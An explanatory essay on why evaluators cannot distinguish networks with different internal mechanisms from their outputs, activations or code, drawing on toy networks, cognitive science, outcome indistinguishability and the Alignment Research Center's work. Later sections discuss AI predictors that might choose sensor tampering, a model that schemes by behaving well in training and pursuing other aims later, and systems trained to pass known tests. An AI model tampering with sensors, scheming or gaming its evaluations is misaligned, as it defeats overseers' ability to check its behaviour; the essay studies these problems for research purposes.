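# Projection indistinguishability: when an evaluator cannot tell different internal structures apart

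## Two networks that give the same answers

Projection indistinguishability means that two systems differ internally but give an evaluator exactly the same observations. The term is not established. Researchers call the problem observational equivalence, non-identifiability, degeneracy or mimicry, depending on the field. Here, a "system" is a trained network or other program, including everything inside it, and an "evaluator" is anyone who draws a conclusion about a system from measurements of it.

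The problem comes up whenever someone tests an AI system and then makes a claim about how it works. A person who tests a language model sees its answers, and perhaps also the probabilities behind them or the activity of some of its parts. If a model that works differently would have produced the same observations, those observations cannot support a claim about how this one works.

### What is inside a network

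A neural network uses layers of simple units to turn one list of numbers, the input, into another, the output. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total on. In most networks, the unit also applies a fixed step to the total before passing it on, such as replacing negative totals with zero. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs are good enough. A large language model has the same basic ingredients, with billions of weights.

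Claims about the inside of a network can concern its architecture, its representations or its mechanism. The architecture is the fixed layout, meaning the kinds of layers and how they connect. Two networks can share an architecture and differ in every weight. A representation is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a chosen layer, so it depends on the weights as well as the layout. The mechanism is the series of causal steps by which the system gets from input to output, and the term is definite only once the speaker has fixed a level of detail. *Behavior versus structure*, an undated wiki page on the theory of artificial agents, illustrates mechanism with quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by different steps.

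A projection is the map from a whole system to what the evaluator observes of it. The word comes from geometry, where a ball and an upright cylinder can cast the same round shadow if the light is directly overhead. The shadow shows some facts about the object but not others, such as its height. All the systems that give the same observations form an equivalence class. In *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space*, Honavar, Keshri and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to learning theory, using a map from each setting of a network's parameters to the predictions the network then makes. Two settings are equivalent when they produce the same predictions.

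### Network A and network B

These two networks are small enough to check by hand. Each takes two numbers, x1 and x2, passes them through one hidden layer of two units, and outputs one number. The units only multiply and add.

| | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | x1 | x2 | unit 1 + unit 2 |
| Network B | x1 + x2 | x2 | unit 1 |

For the input (3, 5), the hidden units of A hold 3 and 5, those of B hold 8 and 5, and both networks output 8. Both compute x1 + x2 for every possible input, so an evaluator who sees only the answers will never find a difference, no matter how many inputs they test.

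The representations do differ. A common way to compare two patterns of activity is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In A, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the hidden patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), with cosine 0. In B, the same inputs produce (1, 0) and (1, 1), with cosine 1/√2, or about 0.71. Doing this for every pair of inputs in some set gives a similarity matrix, a table of how alike the representations of each pair are. With (1, 1) as a third input, the entries are:

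| Pair of inputs | Cosine in A | Cosine in B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Researchers often condense the comparison of two networks into a similarity score, a single number for how alike their representations are over a set of inputs. But even the full table describes only the hidden layer and doesn't show how the output uses it.

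To find that out, the evaluator can intervene, which means setting an internal activity to a chosen value and observing what changes. If the evaluator sets the second hidden unit to zero, the output of A becomes x1, so for (3, 5) it falls from 8 to 3, while the output of B stays at 8. Setting the first unit to zero instead leaves A with x2, which is 5, and B with 0. Both units contribute to the answer in A, but only the first does in B.

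Anyone who recorded the second unit of B could read x2 from it without error. But B's output never uses that unit, so it would be wrong to conclude that B stores x2 there in order to add it in later. The second unit of A has exactly the same activity on every input, and A's output does use it. So an evaluator who records the second unit and the answers over every possible input gets identical data from the two networks, even though the unit affects the output only in A.

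Whether this difference matters depends on how someone plans to use the network. A and B are interchangeable for a user who only wants sums, but an engineer who deletes the second unit to save memory would break A and leave B intact. The difference matters more when the networks match only on the inputs that somebody tested. In discussing dangerous behaviour, *Behavior versus structure* points out that a system's internal structure determines what it does on all inputs, including untested ones.

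A and B have the same architecture, but networks with different architectures can also give the same answers. A network with no hidden layer, whose two inputs connect directly to the output with a weight of 1 each, also computes x1 + x2. Other differences between networks would matter to hardly anyone. Honavar and colleagues give the example of reordering the hidden units, along with their outgoing weights to match, which changes the list of parameters but not the predictions.

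Saying that two networks differ inside is not very informative until we name the property that differs. A property is identifiable under a projection if, within each equivalence class, it has the same value for every network. If the projection shows the answers to all inputs, we can identify whether a network computes the sum, but not whether it needs its second hidden unit, because A and B are in the same class and differ on that property.

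### What the evaluator gets to see

One projection is finer than another if the evaluator could work out the coarser observation from the finer one. The rows below that mention units assume that the evaluator also sees the outputs.

| Projection | What it shows | Does it separate A from B? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark score | One number for performance on a fixed set of test questions | No |
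| Answers | The output for each input | No |
| Output probabilities | How likely the system makes each possible answer | No |
| Some recorded units | Part of the internal activity | Only if unit 1 is among them |
| All units | The complete internal activity for each input | Yes |
| All units with interventions | The activity, and what changes when the evaluator alters it | Yes, and it shows which units the output depends on |

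A benchmark score is coarse because systems that give different answers receive the same score if they get equally many right. Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, calls each score a one-dimensional projection of a model and compares it to an X-ray of a body. Collecting more scores of this kind does not help tell A and B apart. Honavar and colleagues prove that any loss computed from a network's predictions is the same for all networks with the same predictions, so no score based on answers can distinguish networks that give the same answers.

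A and B output a plain number, so the row for output probabilities depends on a fixed rule that turns that number into a probability of "yes". Any such rule gives the same probability for both networks. In a language model, the probabilities carry more information than the answers, because two models can favour the same word with very different confidence.

Recording every unit is enough to tell A and B apart, but it fails for a slightly different pair. Suppose both hidden units hold x1 + x2, and one version of the network copies the first unit to the output while the other copies the second. Every unit then has the same activity in both versions for every input. Setting the second unit to zero reveals the difference, because the first version's output stays the same while the second version's output becomes 0.

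An evaluator could also read the weights. In a network with six weights, this is enough to tell the two networks apart, because the evaluator can see the zero weight on B's second unit. With billions of weights, the evaluator can read every number but still has to work out what they do together, which is why the recordings and interventions are needed.

### Older versions of the problem

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore studied this question for machines with a finite number of internal states. The experimenter feeds in symbols and reads the symbols that come out, but cannot look inside the machine. Two machines are indistinguishable when no such experiment yields different outputs. Moore also proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there is another machine that would give the same results in that experiment but different results in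 some further one.

In psychology, the problem arose in a debate about mental images. Some held that people store visual information in something like a picture, and others that they store it as abstract propositions, the same format they use for what they hear or read. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the debate because nobody can test a representation alone. Behaviour depends on both a representation and the processes that operate on it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

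The argument is short enough to give in full. Split a theory of the mind into an encoding step E, which turns a stimulus into an internal representation, a transformation T, which turns one representation into another, and a decoding step D, which turns a representation into a response. Now take a second format and suppose that a one-to-one map f translates the first format into it, with an inverse f⁻¹ that a program could compute. Build the rival theory as follows:

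- encode with E, then translate with f
- to transform, translate back with f⁻¹, apply T, and translate forward again with f
- to respond, translate back with f⁻¹ and apply D

Each f⁻¹ cancels an f, so the rival gives the same response to every stimulus. Applying this recipe to network A produces network B. The map f takes A's hidden pattern (a, b) to (a + b, b), and its inverse f⁻¹ takes (p, q) to (p − q, q). A decodes by adding its two units, so B must decode by computing (p − q) + q, which equals p, its first unit.

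Anderson also analyzed a real experiment, by Cooper and Shepard, in which people judge whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. In the picture theory, a grid of ones and zeros rotates by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, and the subject then compares it with a stored grid. In the propositional theory, the letter is a list of line segments with their angles, and at each step one orientation value changes by the same small amount. The steps correspond one to one, so the propositional theory can also reproduce the response times, but only if each of its steps takes as long as the matching step in the picture theory. Anderson granted that knowledge of the brain might rule out that assumption. He explicitly made an exception to his conclusion for decisive physiological data, and he thought that parsimony and efficiency might somewhat reduce the number of candidate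 theories.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem does not support these conclusions. Among the fallacies he listed is the assumption that an invertible function connects the corresponding states of rival theories. His objection is fair, because proving that some mimic exists does not show that the two theories psychologists actually hold mimic each other. But two systems can behave identically even when no invertible function connects their states. A network whose only hidden unit holds x1 + x2 gives all of A's answers, yet it represents (1, 0) and (0, 1) identically, so no function could recover A's hidden pattern from it.

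Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued for the propositional side, drew the distinction that fits A and B best. As defined in *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a post in a University of Southampton course archive, two systems are weakly equivalent if they match only in input and output, and strongly equivalent if their programs match too, including internal states, whatever hardware they run on. A and B are weakly equivalent. In *What has language to do with perception?*, a 1978 conference paper, Pylyshyn wanted more than weak equivalence from a theory of the mind. He thought an explanation must do more than "predict or duplicate" a phenomenon, noting that a multiple regression equation can also predict. It must also identify which properties of the system produce the behaviour, and which of those stay fixed from one task to the next.

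Pylyshyn called the fixed part the functional architecture, meaning the basic operations available to the mind rather than the layout of a network's layers. In *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, he asked what evidence could reveal those operations. He looked beyond correct answers to reaction times, what people say aloud while solving a problem, and mistakes. Several researchers had already used children's subtraction errors alone to infer a large number of detailed steps and rules behind what looked like random slips. He argued that signs of an intermediate step show that an operation is not basic, but that a failure to find any shows much less, because the step may be there and nobody has yet thought of a way to detect it.

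## Three ways in which an evaluator can fail to tell systems apart

Pylyshyn's warning about steps that nobody has yet detected applies to any comparison of two systems. An evaluator who finds no difference may have missed one, and this can happen in three ways. In exact indistinguishability, the projection discards the difference, so both systems give the same observations. In statistical indistinguishability, the observations differ, but too little to detect with the evaluator's data. In computational indistinguishability, the data contain the difference, but every test that would find it needs more computation than the evaluator has available.

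The remedy depends on which of these has happened. Exact indistinguishability calls for a finer projection, because more data of the same kind will never resolve it. A larger sample can reveal a small statistical difference. Detecting a computational difference requires a more efficient test or a much faster computer.

### Equal observations

Write P(s) for what the evaluator observes of a system s. If the projection shows a network's answers, P(s) is the complete list of them. Two systems s and t are exactly indistinguishable under P when P(s) = P(t), and the equivalence class of s is

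class(s) = { t : P(t) = P(s) }

Each system falls into exactly one class because matching is transitive, meaning that if s matches t and t matches u, then s matches u.

Let q be a property, such as whether a network needs its second hidden unit. To settle q, the evaluator needs a function g that turns each observation into the right value of q, so that q(s) = g(P(s)) for every candidate system s. The constancy rule implies that such a function exists, and so the projection P can settle q, if and only if q is identifiable, meaning that it has the same value throughout each equivalence class.

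To prove this, suppose g exists, and take two systems s and t from the same class. Then P(s) = P(t), so g returns the same value for both, and q(s) = q(t). Conversely, suppose q has one value throughout each class. For each observation, let g return the value of q shared by all the systems that produce that observation. This g returns the correct value of q for every system. Honavar and colleagues use this second step when they rewrite a network's prediction loss as a function of its behaviour alone.

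By the constancy rule, no analysis of the answers can tell network A from network B. But the rule depends on which systems are candidates. Suppose an engineer knows that a pruning program has deleted every unit the output did not need. That excludes B, so if A and B were the only candidates, the network must be A. The engineer reaches this conclusion from knowing how the network was made, without any help from the answers.

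A projection that doesn't determine a property in general can still determine it for some systems. A benchmark score of 60% doesn't show whether a model got question 7 right, but a score of 100% does, because every model with that score got it right. The rule guarantees only that g exists, not that it is easy to compute, which will matter for the computational case.

When P′ is finer than P, some function h turns the observation under P′ into the observation under P, so P(s) = h(P′(s)). If two systems match under P′, applying h to both observations shows that they also match under P. So a finer projection can split a class into smaller ones but never merges two classes, and P′ settles every property that P settles.

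This guarantee holds only if the evaluator keeps the old observations. For example, a network could have the same hidden units as A but subtract the second unit instead of adding it. Its answers would differ from A's, but an evaluator who switched from observing the answers to recording the second unit could no longer tell the two networks apart.

### Directions that never reach the output

When the projection is linear, we can calculate exactly what it hides. *Platonic Projection Structures* (Ishii, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) does this for a network's internal states, the possible patterns of activity in one layer. Here the evaluator has to tell apart two states rather than two whole networks, but the constancy rule works the same way.

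They represent the observation by a matrix Π, the observation operator. It is symmetric, and the number ⟨v, Πv⟩, which one gets by multiplying v and Πv entry by entry and adding up, is never negative. The kernel of Π is the set of vectors that Π turns into zero. Two states v₁ and v₂ are equivalent when their difference lies in the kernel, because then

Πv₁ − Πv₂ = Π(v₁ − v₂) = 0.

No method that works only from Πv can separate systems with the same Πv. If a network computes its output y from its last hidden layer z as y = Wz, the operator is Π = WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped. Π has the same kernel as W, because if WᵀWz is zero, then so is ⟨z, WᵀWz⟩, which is the squared length of Wz, and therefore Wz is zero.

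In network A, W is the row (1, 1), and Π is a two-by-two matrix of ones. Π maps (1, −1) to zero, so raising one hidden unit and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the output. For example, the hidden states (3, 5), (4, 4) and (8, 0) all give 8. In network B, W is (1, 0), and the kernel consists of all multiples of (0, 1). The second unit can therefore take any value without changing the output, as the intervention on B also showed.

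Ishii and colleagues also define a single number, O(v) = ⟨v, Πv⟩. For a linear output, O is the output's squared length. It is a coarser projection than Πv because outputs of 8 and −8 both give 64. The researchers tested the theory in an artificial eight-dimensional space, with an operator that hid four dimensions. Changes along the hidden directions left O the same up to rounding error, while changes along the visible ones altered it roughly in proportion to the square of their size. The algebra guarantees both results, so the experiment checks the calculation but provides no evidence about trained networks.

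Another of their demonstrations, which bears more directly on how people interpret networks, uses SHAP, a popular method that gives each variable a share of the credit for a model's output. They placed one variable outside what SHAP could observe, and SHAP gave it almost no credit, even though changing that variable before the projection changed the output. When they added it to the observed variables, it received credit. An evaluator who took the first result as proof that the variable had no influence would have been wrong.

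Ishii and colleagues' framework covers only linear observations, so it leaves out softmax, the nonlinear step that language models usually use to turn their outputs into probabilities. Softmax hides more than the kernel of W does, because adding the same amount to every output leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

Even in the linear case, a direction can be visible in principle but very faint. The operator Π stretches certain directions by fixed factors, its eigenvalues, and a factor of zero means the direction is invisible. If the factor is 0.0001, moving the state by 1 in that direction changes the output by the square root of 0.0001, which is 0.01. A perfect instrument would register this change, but if each reading is off by about 0.1, the evaluator will learn almost nothing from a single reading.

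### Differences too small for the sample

Chance also enters because language models usually draw their answers at random from the probabilities they compute. The evaluator then sees a sample, and a second sample from the same model would look different. Let a test T be any procedure that takes the data and returns 1 or 0. Its advantage in telling s from t is

Adv_T(s, t) = | Pr[T = 1 on data from s] − Pr[T = 1 on data from t] |.

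An advantage of 0 means the test is useless for this pair, and an advantage of 1 means it never makes a mistake. If a fair coin decides which system the evaluator gets, the best guess based on T is right with probability ½ + ½ Adv_T(s, t). For example, if s answers "yes" to some question 50% of the time and t 54% of the time, the test that looks at one answer has an advantage of 0.04, and the guess is right 52% of the time. The evaluator can do better with more answers, and the number needed depends on the size of the difference.

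Two systems are indistinguishable at tolerance ε, for a given set of tests, if no test in the set has an advantage above ε. Setting ε to zero and allowing every possible test gives exact indistinguishability, with the probabilities of the data as the observation. With any larger tolerance, indistinguishability is not transitive, so it does not sort systems into classes. Suppose ε = 0.05, each test uses one answer, and another system u answers "yes" 58% of the time. Then s is indistinguishable from t, and t from u, but s and u can be told apart because their probabilities of answering "yes" differ by 0.08.

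What remains is a bound on how fast the differences add up:

Adv_T(s, u) ≤ Adv_T(s, t) + Adv_T(t, u)

Over ten steps, the total difference can reach 10ε. For example, a developer might compare each new version of a model only with the previous one, at the same tolerance of 0.05. If every update raises the rate of "yes" by 4 percentage points, each comparison passes, but after ten updates the rate has gone from 50% to 90%. The developer would have caught the change at the second update by comparing each version with the original.

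The constancy rule has a counterpart here, because any procedure for deciding whether a system has some property is itself a test. Suppose s has the property, t lacks it, and the procedure's advantage on this pair is at most ε. The probability of misclassifying s plus the probability of misclassifying t is then at least 1 − ε, so the procedure misclassifies at least one of them with probability (1 − ε)/2 or more. At a tolerance of 0.05, that is an error rate of at least 47.5%, hardly better than a coin toss. So if a yes-or-no property changes along a chain of small updates, the evaluator cannot reliably classify both the version just before the change and the version just after it.

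### Differences too expensive to find

The definition of advantage also covers the computational case, with the set of tests limited to those that stay within a budget of computation. This limit can greatly reduce the evaluator's advantage. For example, a pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. With a seed of 100 bits and an output of a million, it can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. An evaluator with unlimited time could try every seed and would almost never mistake a truly random string for one of the generator's. But nobody can try 2¹⁰⁰ seeds, and cryptographers design generators so that no known test is much faster.

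Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, apply this idea to programs that predict events, such as whether a patient will survive for five years. For each patient i, the program gives a probability p̃ᵢ. The real outcome oᵢ* is 1 or 0, and one can also simulate an outcome õᵢ by drawing 1 with probability p̃ᵢ. The program passes at tolerance ε if, for every test A in the permitted set,

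| Pr[A(i, oᵢ*; p̃) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õᵢ; p̃) = 1] | ≤ ε.

This is the same advantage, measured between reality and the program's simulation instead of between two systems. Suppose half the patients are certain to survive and the other half are certain to die, but no efficient computation on their files can predict who is in which half. A program that gives everyone a 50% chance of survival will then pass every efficient test, even though each patient's true probability is 0 or 1. Dwork and colleagues conclude that one can learn an incorrect model whose error no efficient inspection can detect.

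They distinguish four levels of access, using the example of a medical board that audits the program:

| Level | What the board can use |
| --- | --- |
| No access | Patient files with outcomes, which are either all real or all simulated |
| Samples | The same, plus the program's prediction for each of those patients |
| Oracle | The same, plus predictions for any other patient the board asks about |
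| Code | The same, plus the program itself |

Each level gives a finer view of the program than the one above it. At the last level the projection discards nothing, so no two different programs match exactly. They can still be computationally indistinguishable, because the board has to work out what the code does.

When tests have access only to samples, a program of size about s/ε² can pass every test of size s at tolerance ε, however complicated reality is. Size here means the number of elementary operations. When tests have access to an oracle, the program size in the best construction that Dwork and colleagues give grows far faster, roughly as s·q^(1/ε²) with a constant in the exponent, where q is the number of questions the board may ask. They also show that much of this growth is unavoidable if a well-studied counting problem about networks of connected points is as hard as researchers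 believe.

An oracle helps so much because the board can check the program's answers against each other. Suppose questions come in several levels, and the answer to a hard question follows quickly from the answers to some easier ones. A board that could never solve the hard question alone can query the program on the easier ones, combine the answers and compare the result with the program's answer to the hard one. The board can then use answers at that level to check answers to still harder questions. To pass, the program has to be right at nearly every level. Dwork and colleagues take this as a scientific argument that auditors of risk-scoring software, such as the kind American courts use, should at least be able to query it. Records of past predictions allow only much weaker tests.

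Their method for building a program that passes starts with any predictor and looks for a permitted test that the predictor fails. It then corrects the predictor in the direction indicated by that test, and repeats until the predictor fails none of the permitted tests. A developer who knows the tests can therefore train a system to pass them, and passing is no evidence of how the system would do on other tests.

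### Primes and Carmichael numbers

Dwork and colleagues compare predictions with reality and do not consider how the program produces them. To assess claims about internal structure, the evaluator needs to know whether an efficient test can distinguish two mechanisms that lead to the same result. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* addresses this question. It comes from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests. The paper's hardest example is from number theory.

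The Fermat test is a quick check of whether a number n is prime. The tester picks a random whole number a below n, called the base, computes aⁿ, and divides by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. Repeated squaring makes this fast even for numbers with hundreds of digits, which nobody knows how to factor quickly on an ordinary computer. A prime passes with every base. Most other numbers fail with some bases, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass with all of them.

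The smallest Carmichael number is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. To see why it passes, subtract 1 from the number and from each of its prime factors:

| Prime factor p | p − 1 | 560 ÷ (p − 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2 | 280 |
| 11 | 10 | 56 |
| 17 | 16 | 35 |

By Fermat's little theorem, if a prime p does not divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. For the primes 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by any of these primes that does not divide a, and multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder. If the prime does divide a, both remainders are 0. Therefore a⁵⁶¹ − a is always a multiple of 3, 11 and 17, and so of their product, 561.

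In general, n passes with every base when p − 1 divides n − 1 for each prime factor p and no prime factor occurs twice. (The Center's post omits the second condition. Without it, 4 would qualify, although 4 fails with base 2.) Primes and Carmichael numbers meet these conditions for different reasons. A prime meets them trivially, because its only prime factor is itself, while a Carmichael number meets them because p − 1 happens to divide n − 1 for each of its several distinct prime factors.

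The Rabin-Miller test can tell them apart. It uses the fact that when n is prime, only the remainders 1 and n − 1 have squares that leave remainder 1. This is because x² − 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1), and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. The test starts from the remainder of a^(n−1), which is 1 for a prime, and keeps halving the exponent while the remainder is 1. If a remainder other than 1 or n − 1 appears, n is not prime.

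For 561 and base 2, the remainders are:

| Power of 2 | Remainder on division by 561 |
| --- | --- |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1, so it leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561. But 67 is neither 1 nor 560, so 561 cannot be prime. Here we can also recover factors of 561. The product 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, and the greatest common divisors of 561 with 66 and 68 are 33 and 17, whose product is 561. The prime 563 passes the same check, because 2⁵⁶² leaves remainder 1 and 2²⁸¹ leaves remainder 562, which is n − 1.

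If the evaluator sees only whether a number passes the Fermat test with each base, 561 and 563 are exactly indistinguishable. But the evaluator can also examine the numbers themselves. Anyone can factor a number this small by hand. For a number with hundreds of digits, telling the two kinds apart depends on whether somebody knows a fast test that separates primes from Carmichael numbers. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before they found such a test, which the Center dates to the 1970s.

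### Is there always an affordable test?

The Center is interested in this because it worries about AI systems that choose actions by predicting what cameras and other sensors will show. Such a system may predict that the cameras will show smiling people because the people will be happy, or because the action involves tampering with the cameras. If nobody can tell these cases apart by looking inside the predictor, a search for actions whose predicted sensor readings look good may select the tampering.

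Searching makes the problem worse than it appears from random checks. Carmichael numbers are so rare that someone who tests random numbers will hardly ever find one. But if we search for a number that passes the Fermat test and has a property that is rare among primes but common among composite numbers, we may get a Carmichael number.

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that an efficient test can always distinguish two sufficiently distinct mechanisms. Suppose a program f can return 1 for either of two clearly different reasons. For any input x with f(x) = 1, an efficient test should then show which reason applies. Unlike networks A and B, which had one mechanism each, f contains both mechanisms. The author guessed that there was "maybe a 20% chance" that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

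The author knew of no counterexample to the conjecture, which counts in its favour. Primality comes closest, but there are good tests for it. It would also be odd if a hidden structure in a program affected its behaviour but left no detectable trace.

That intuition is weaker than it looks, however, because the result of the Fermat test depends on a number's factors even though the test never computes them. Similarly, the determinant, a number computed from a table of numbers, can reveal that two groups of items can be paired up, but not how to pair them. A claim about all programs would also have consequences for number theory and many other fields, and the author thought such a sweeping claim was probably false. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence for the conjecture because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms", so a defender can always reply that the mechanisms in a proposed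 counterexample were not really distinct.

A test may also exist without any known way to find it. A training process might discover the Fermat test but not Rabin-Miller, which is more complicated, and there is no obvious automatic way to turn the first into the second. Such a method would have to make a fundamental discovery about primes without using any facts about numbers. The post suggests that it might do this by describing the better test in terms of parts of the Fermat test to be randomised. If that description were shorter than the Fermat test, it might be no harder to find. Nobody had such a description, though the author thought one was plausible for a randomised version of AKS, another primality test.

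I think this gap is the more serious problem for an evaluator, because a proof that a test exists is of little use without the test itself.

If the conjecture is false, a researcher might understand every step of the predictor and still have no practical way to tell whether a given prediction involves tampering. The post discusses other defences for that case, including sensors so robust that tampering with them is harder than doing the job properly.

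### What the Center has published since

The Alignment Research Center later published work on a related question, whether surprising behaviour always has an explanation. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had proposed that when an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. The Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, from February 2025, turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible logic circuits, which use simple gates to turn one string of bits into another and always give different outputs for different inputs.

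Suppose such a circuit acts on 3n bits, and no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. A random circuit is extremely unlikely to have this property. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that does too. If we treat these chances as independent, the probability that this never happens is about e^(−2ⁿ), which for n = 10 is less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. But some circuits have the property for a simple reason. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones.

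The conjecture is that a fast program can check a circuit with the help of a hint. For every circuit with the property, the program would accept some hint of manageable length, but for 99% of random circuits it would reject every hint. Testing the circuit on random inputs can't replace the hint, because with n = 100 an evaluator would have to try about 2¹⁰⁰ suitable inputs before finding one that breaks the pattern in a typical random circuit.

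If we replaced 99% with 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, this would mean that whenever no input makes a circuit behave in a certain way, there is a short proof that none does. Most computer scientists doubt this. The 99% version is much weaker, but *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, a reply from March 2025, argues that it implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself under a plausible extra assumption.

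Even a proof of the no-coincidence conjecture would not settle the earlier one. It would show that a hint exists, but not how to find it or which of two mechanisms produced a particular result. According to the preface to *A computational no-coincidence principle* on the Alignment Forum, the conjecture dates to 2023. The Center's confidence in its research programme rests partly on the conjecture, the preface says, but the Center had not worked on it directly for some time.

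Researchers have made less progress on distinguishing mechanisms. The Alignment Research Center uses the term "mechanistic anomaly detection" for detecting when a model produces a good result by the wrong mechanism. In mid-2026, its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reported that nobody had turned this into a well-defined conjecture, and the Center had mostly set aside work on it. The Center describes its current work as doing better than random sampling at understanding what networks output. One success is an algorithm that estimates a simple network's average output from its weights, with less computation than sampling needs. That result is an average over networks with random weights, which lack structure that trained networks have.

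The same post describes an obstacle at the code level of access. It reports that most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient observer can tell which of them a scrambled version came from. If two networks like A and B were scrambled this way, an evaluator who could read every weight would still have no efficient way to recover the mechanism. Nobody has shown that ordinary training produces weights like this, but the Alignment Research Center wants methods that work in the worst case. It plans to watch the training process and record structure as it forms. In our terms, this is a finer projection, because the evaluator sees the history of the weights as well as their final values.

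*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a critical series on the programme, discusses what an explanation of limited size would leave out. A model might behave well in training only to pursue other aims later. The explanation would have to include this scheming, which makes no difference to training performance, while leaving out countless other details that also make no difference. The critic saw no way to do this. In a 2026 reply, ARC said it had much clearer answers to most of the questions in the discussion than a year earlier, but admitted that they might not be more comforting.

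In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the Center in 2026, calls it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he puts the chance that finding them for neural networks is tractable at "less than 50-50". He gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

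## Why one function can be computed in many ways

For every network with a hidden layer, there are other networks that give the same answers, and we can write some of them down in a few seconds. Many differ only in how we label the parts. Others hold different quantities in their hidden units, as networks A and B do.

### Swaps, sign flips and rescaling

One example is a network with one hidden layer of four units. Each unit adds up its inputs and applies tanh, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Reordering the hidden units along with their weights doesn't change the output, and four units have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders.

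We can also flip the sign of a unit. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the sign of every weight into the unit flips the sign of its activity, and flipping the sign of every weight out of it cancels the change. We can flip or not flip each of the four units, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Together with the 24 orderings of the units, this makes 24 × 16 = 384 weight settings that compute the same function, as long as no unit is idle or a copy of another. With ten units there are about 3.7 billion.

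ReLU units, which replace negative totals with zero, allow rescaling but not sign flips. Multiplying the weights into a unit by 10 increases its activity by a factor of 10, and dividing the weights out of it by 10 restores the original output. Any positive factor works, so each ReLU network belongs to an infinite family of networks that compute the same function. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) show in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* that stacking layers creates further symmetries that no single layer has.

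Reordering units or flipping their signs doesn't change a similarity matrix. Many researchers fill the matrix with inner products instead of cosines. For each pair of inputs, they multiply each unit's two activities and add up the products over all units. The order of the units doesn't affect the sum, and flipping a unit's sign changes the sign of both its activities, so their product stays the same. An evaluator who compares similarity matrices would therefore treat all 384 tanh networks as the same, which is what most people would want.

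Rescaling is harder to deal with because it can change the similarity matrix a lot. Suppose two ReLU units have activities (1, 2) for one input and (2, 1) for another, so that the cosine is 0.80. Multiplying the weights into the first unit by 10 changes these patterns to (10, 2) and (20, 1), and raises the cosine to 0.99. An engineer would still call this the same network, as if one quantity were now measured in millimetres instead of centimetres.

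Other changes affect how the network organises the computation. Its units may represent different quantities, or it may do the same work twice. A recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself, may compute the same function as a network without loops.

### All the solutions of a two-layer linear network

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, describe every solution for two-layer linear networks, the kind to which A and B belong. Such a network computes

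h = W₁x, y = W₂h,

where x is the input, h the hidden activity and y the output. Their results cover every weight setting that reaches the lowest possible error on the training data. They hold for any data and any training method, provided the hidden layer isn't narrower than both the input and the output.

For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W₁ by QW₁ and W₂ by W₂Q⁻¹ without changing the function, because Q⁻¹ cancels Q. Q is Anderson's translation between two formats, written as a matrix. If Q has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), this replacement turns network A into network B.

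If H is the table of hidden activities, with one column per input, the similarity matrix is HᵀH. Replacing H with QH changes this matrix to HᵀQᵀQH. Rotations and reflections don't affect the similarity matrix, because QᵀQ is the identity matrix for them, but most other choices of Q do.

Q does not account for all the ways to compute the same function, because a hidden layer can also carry information that the task doesn't need. The addition task needs only the sum x1 + x2, but networks A and B also carry the difference x1 − x2 into the hidden layer, and their output weights then ignore it. Another network could drop the difference at the first step. Since an invertible Q never destroys information, it can't turn a network that keeps the difference into one that drops it.

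Braun and colleagues define four overlapping families of solutions according to what a network keeps small besides its training error. Size is measured by the sum of the squares of all the entries.

| Family | What it keeps as small as possible | Similarity matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General linear solutions | Nothing further | Almost any |
| Least-squares solutions | Size of the overall map W₂W₁ | Almost any |
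| Minimum-representation-norm solutions | Size of the hidden activity on the training inputs, plus size of W₂ | One, which depends only on the training data |
| Minimum-weight-norm solutions | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | One, which depends only on the training data |

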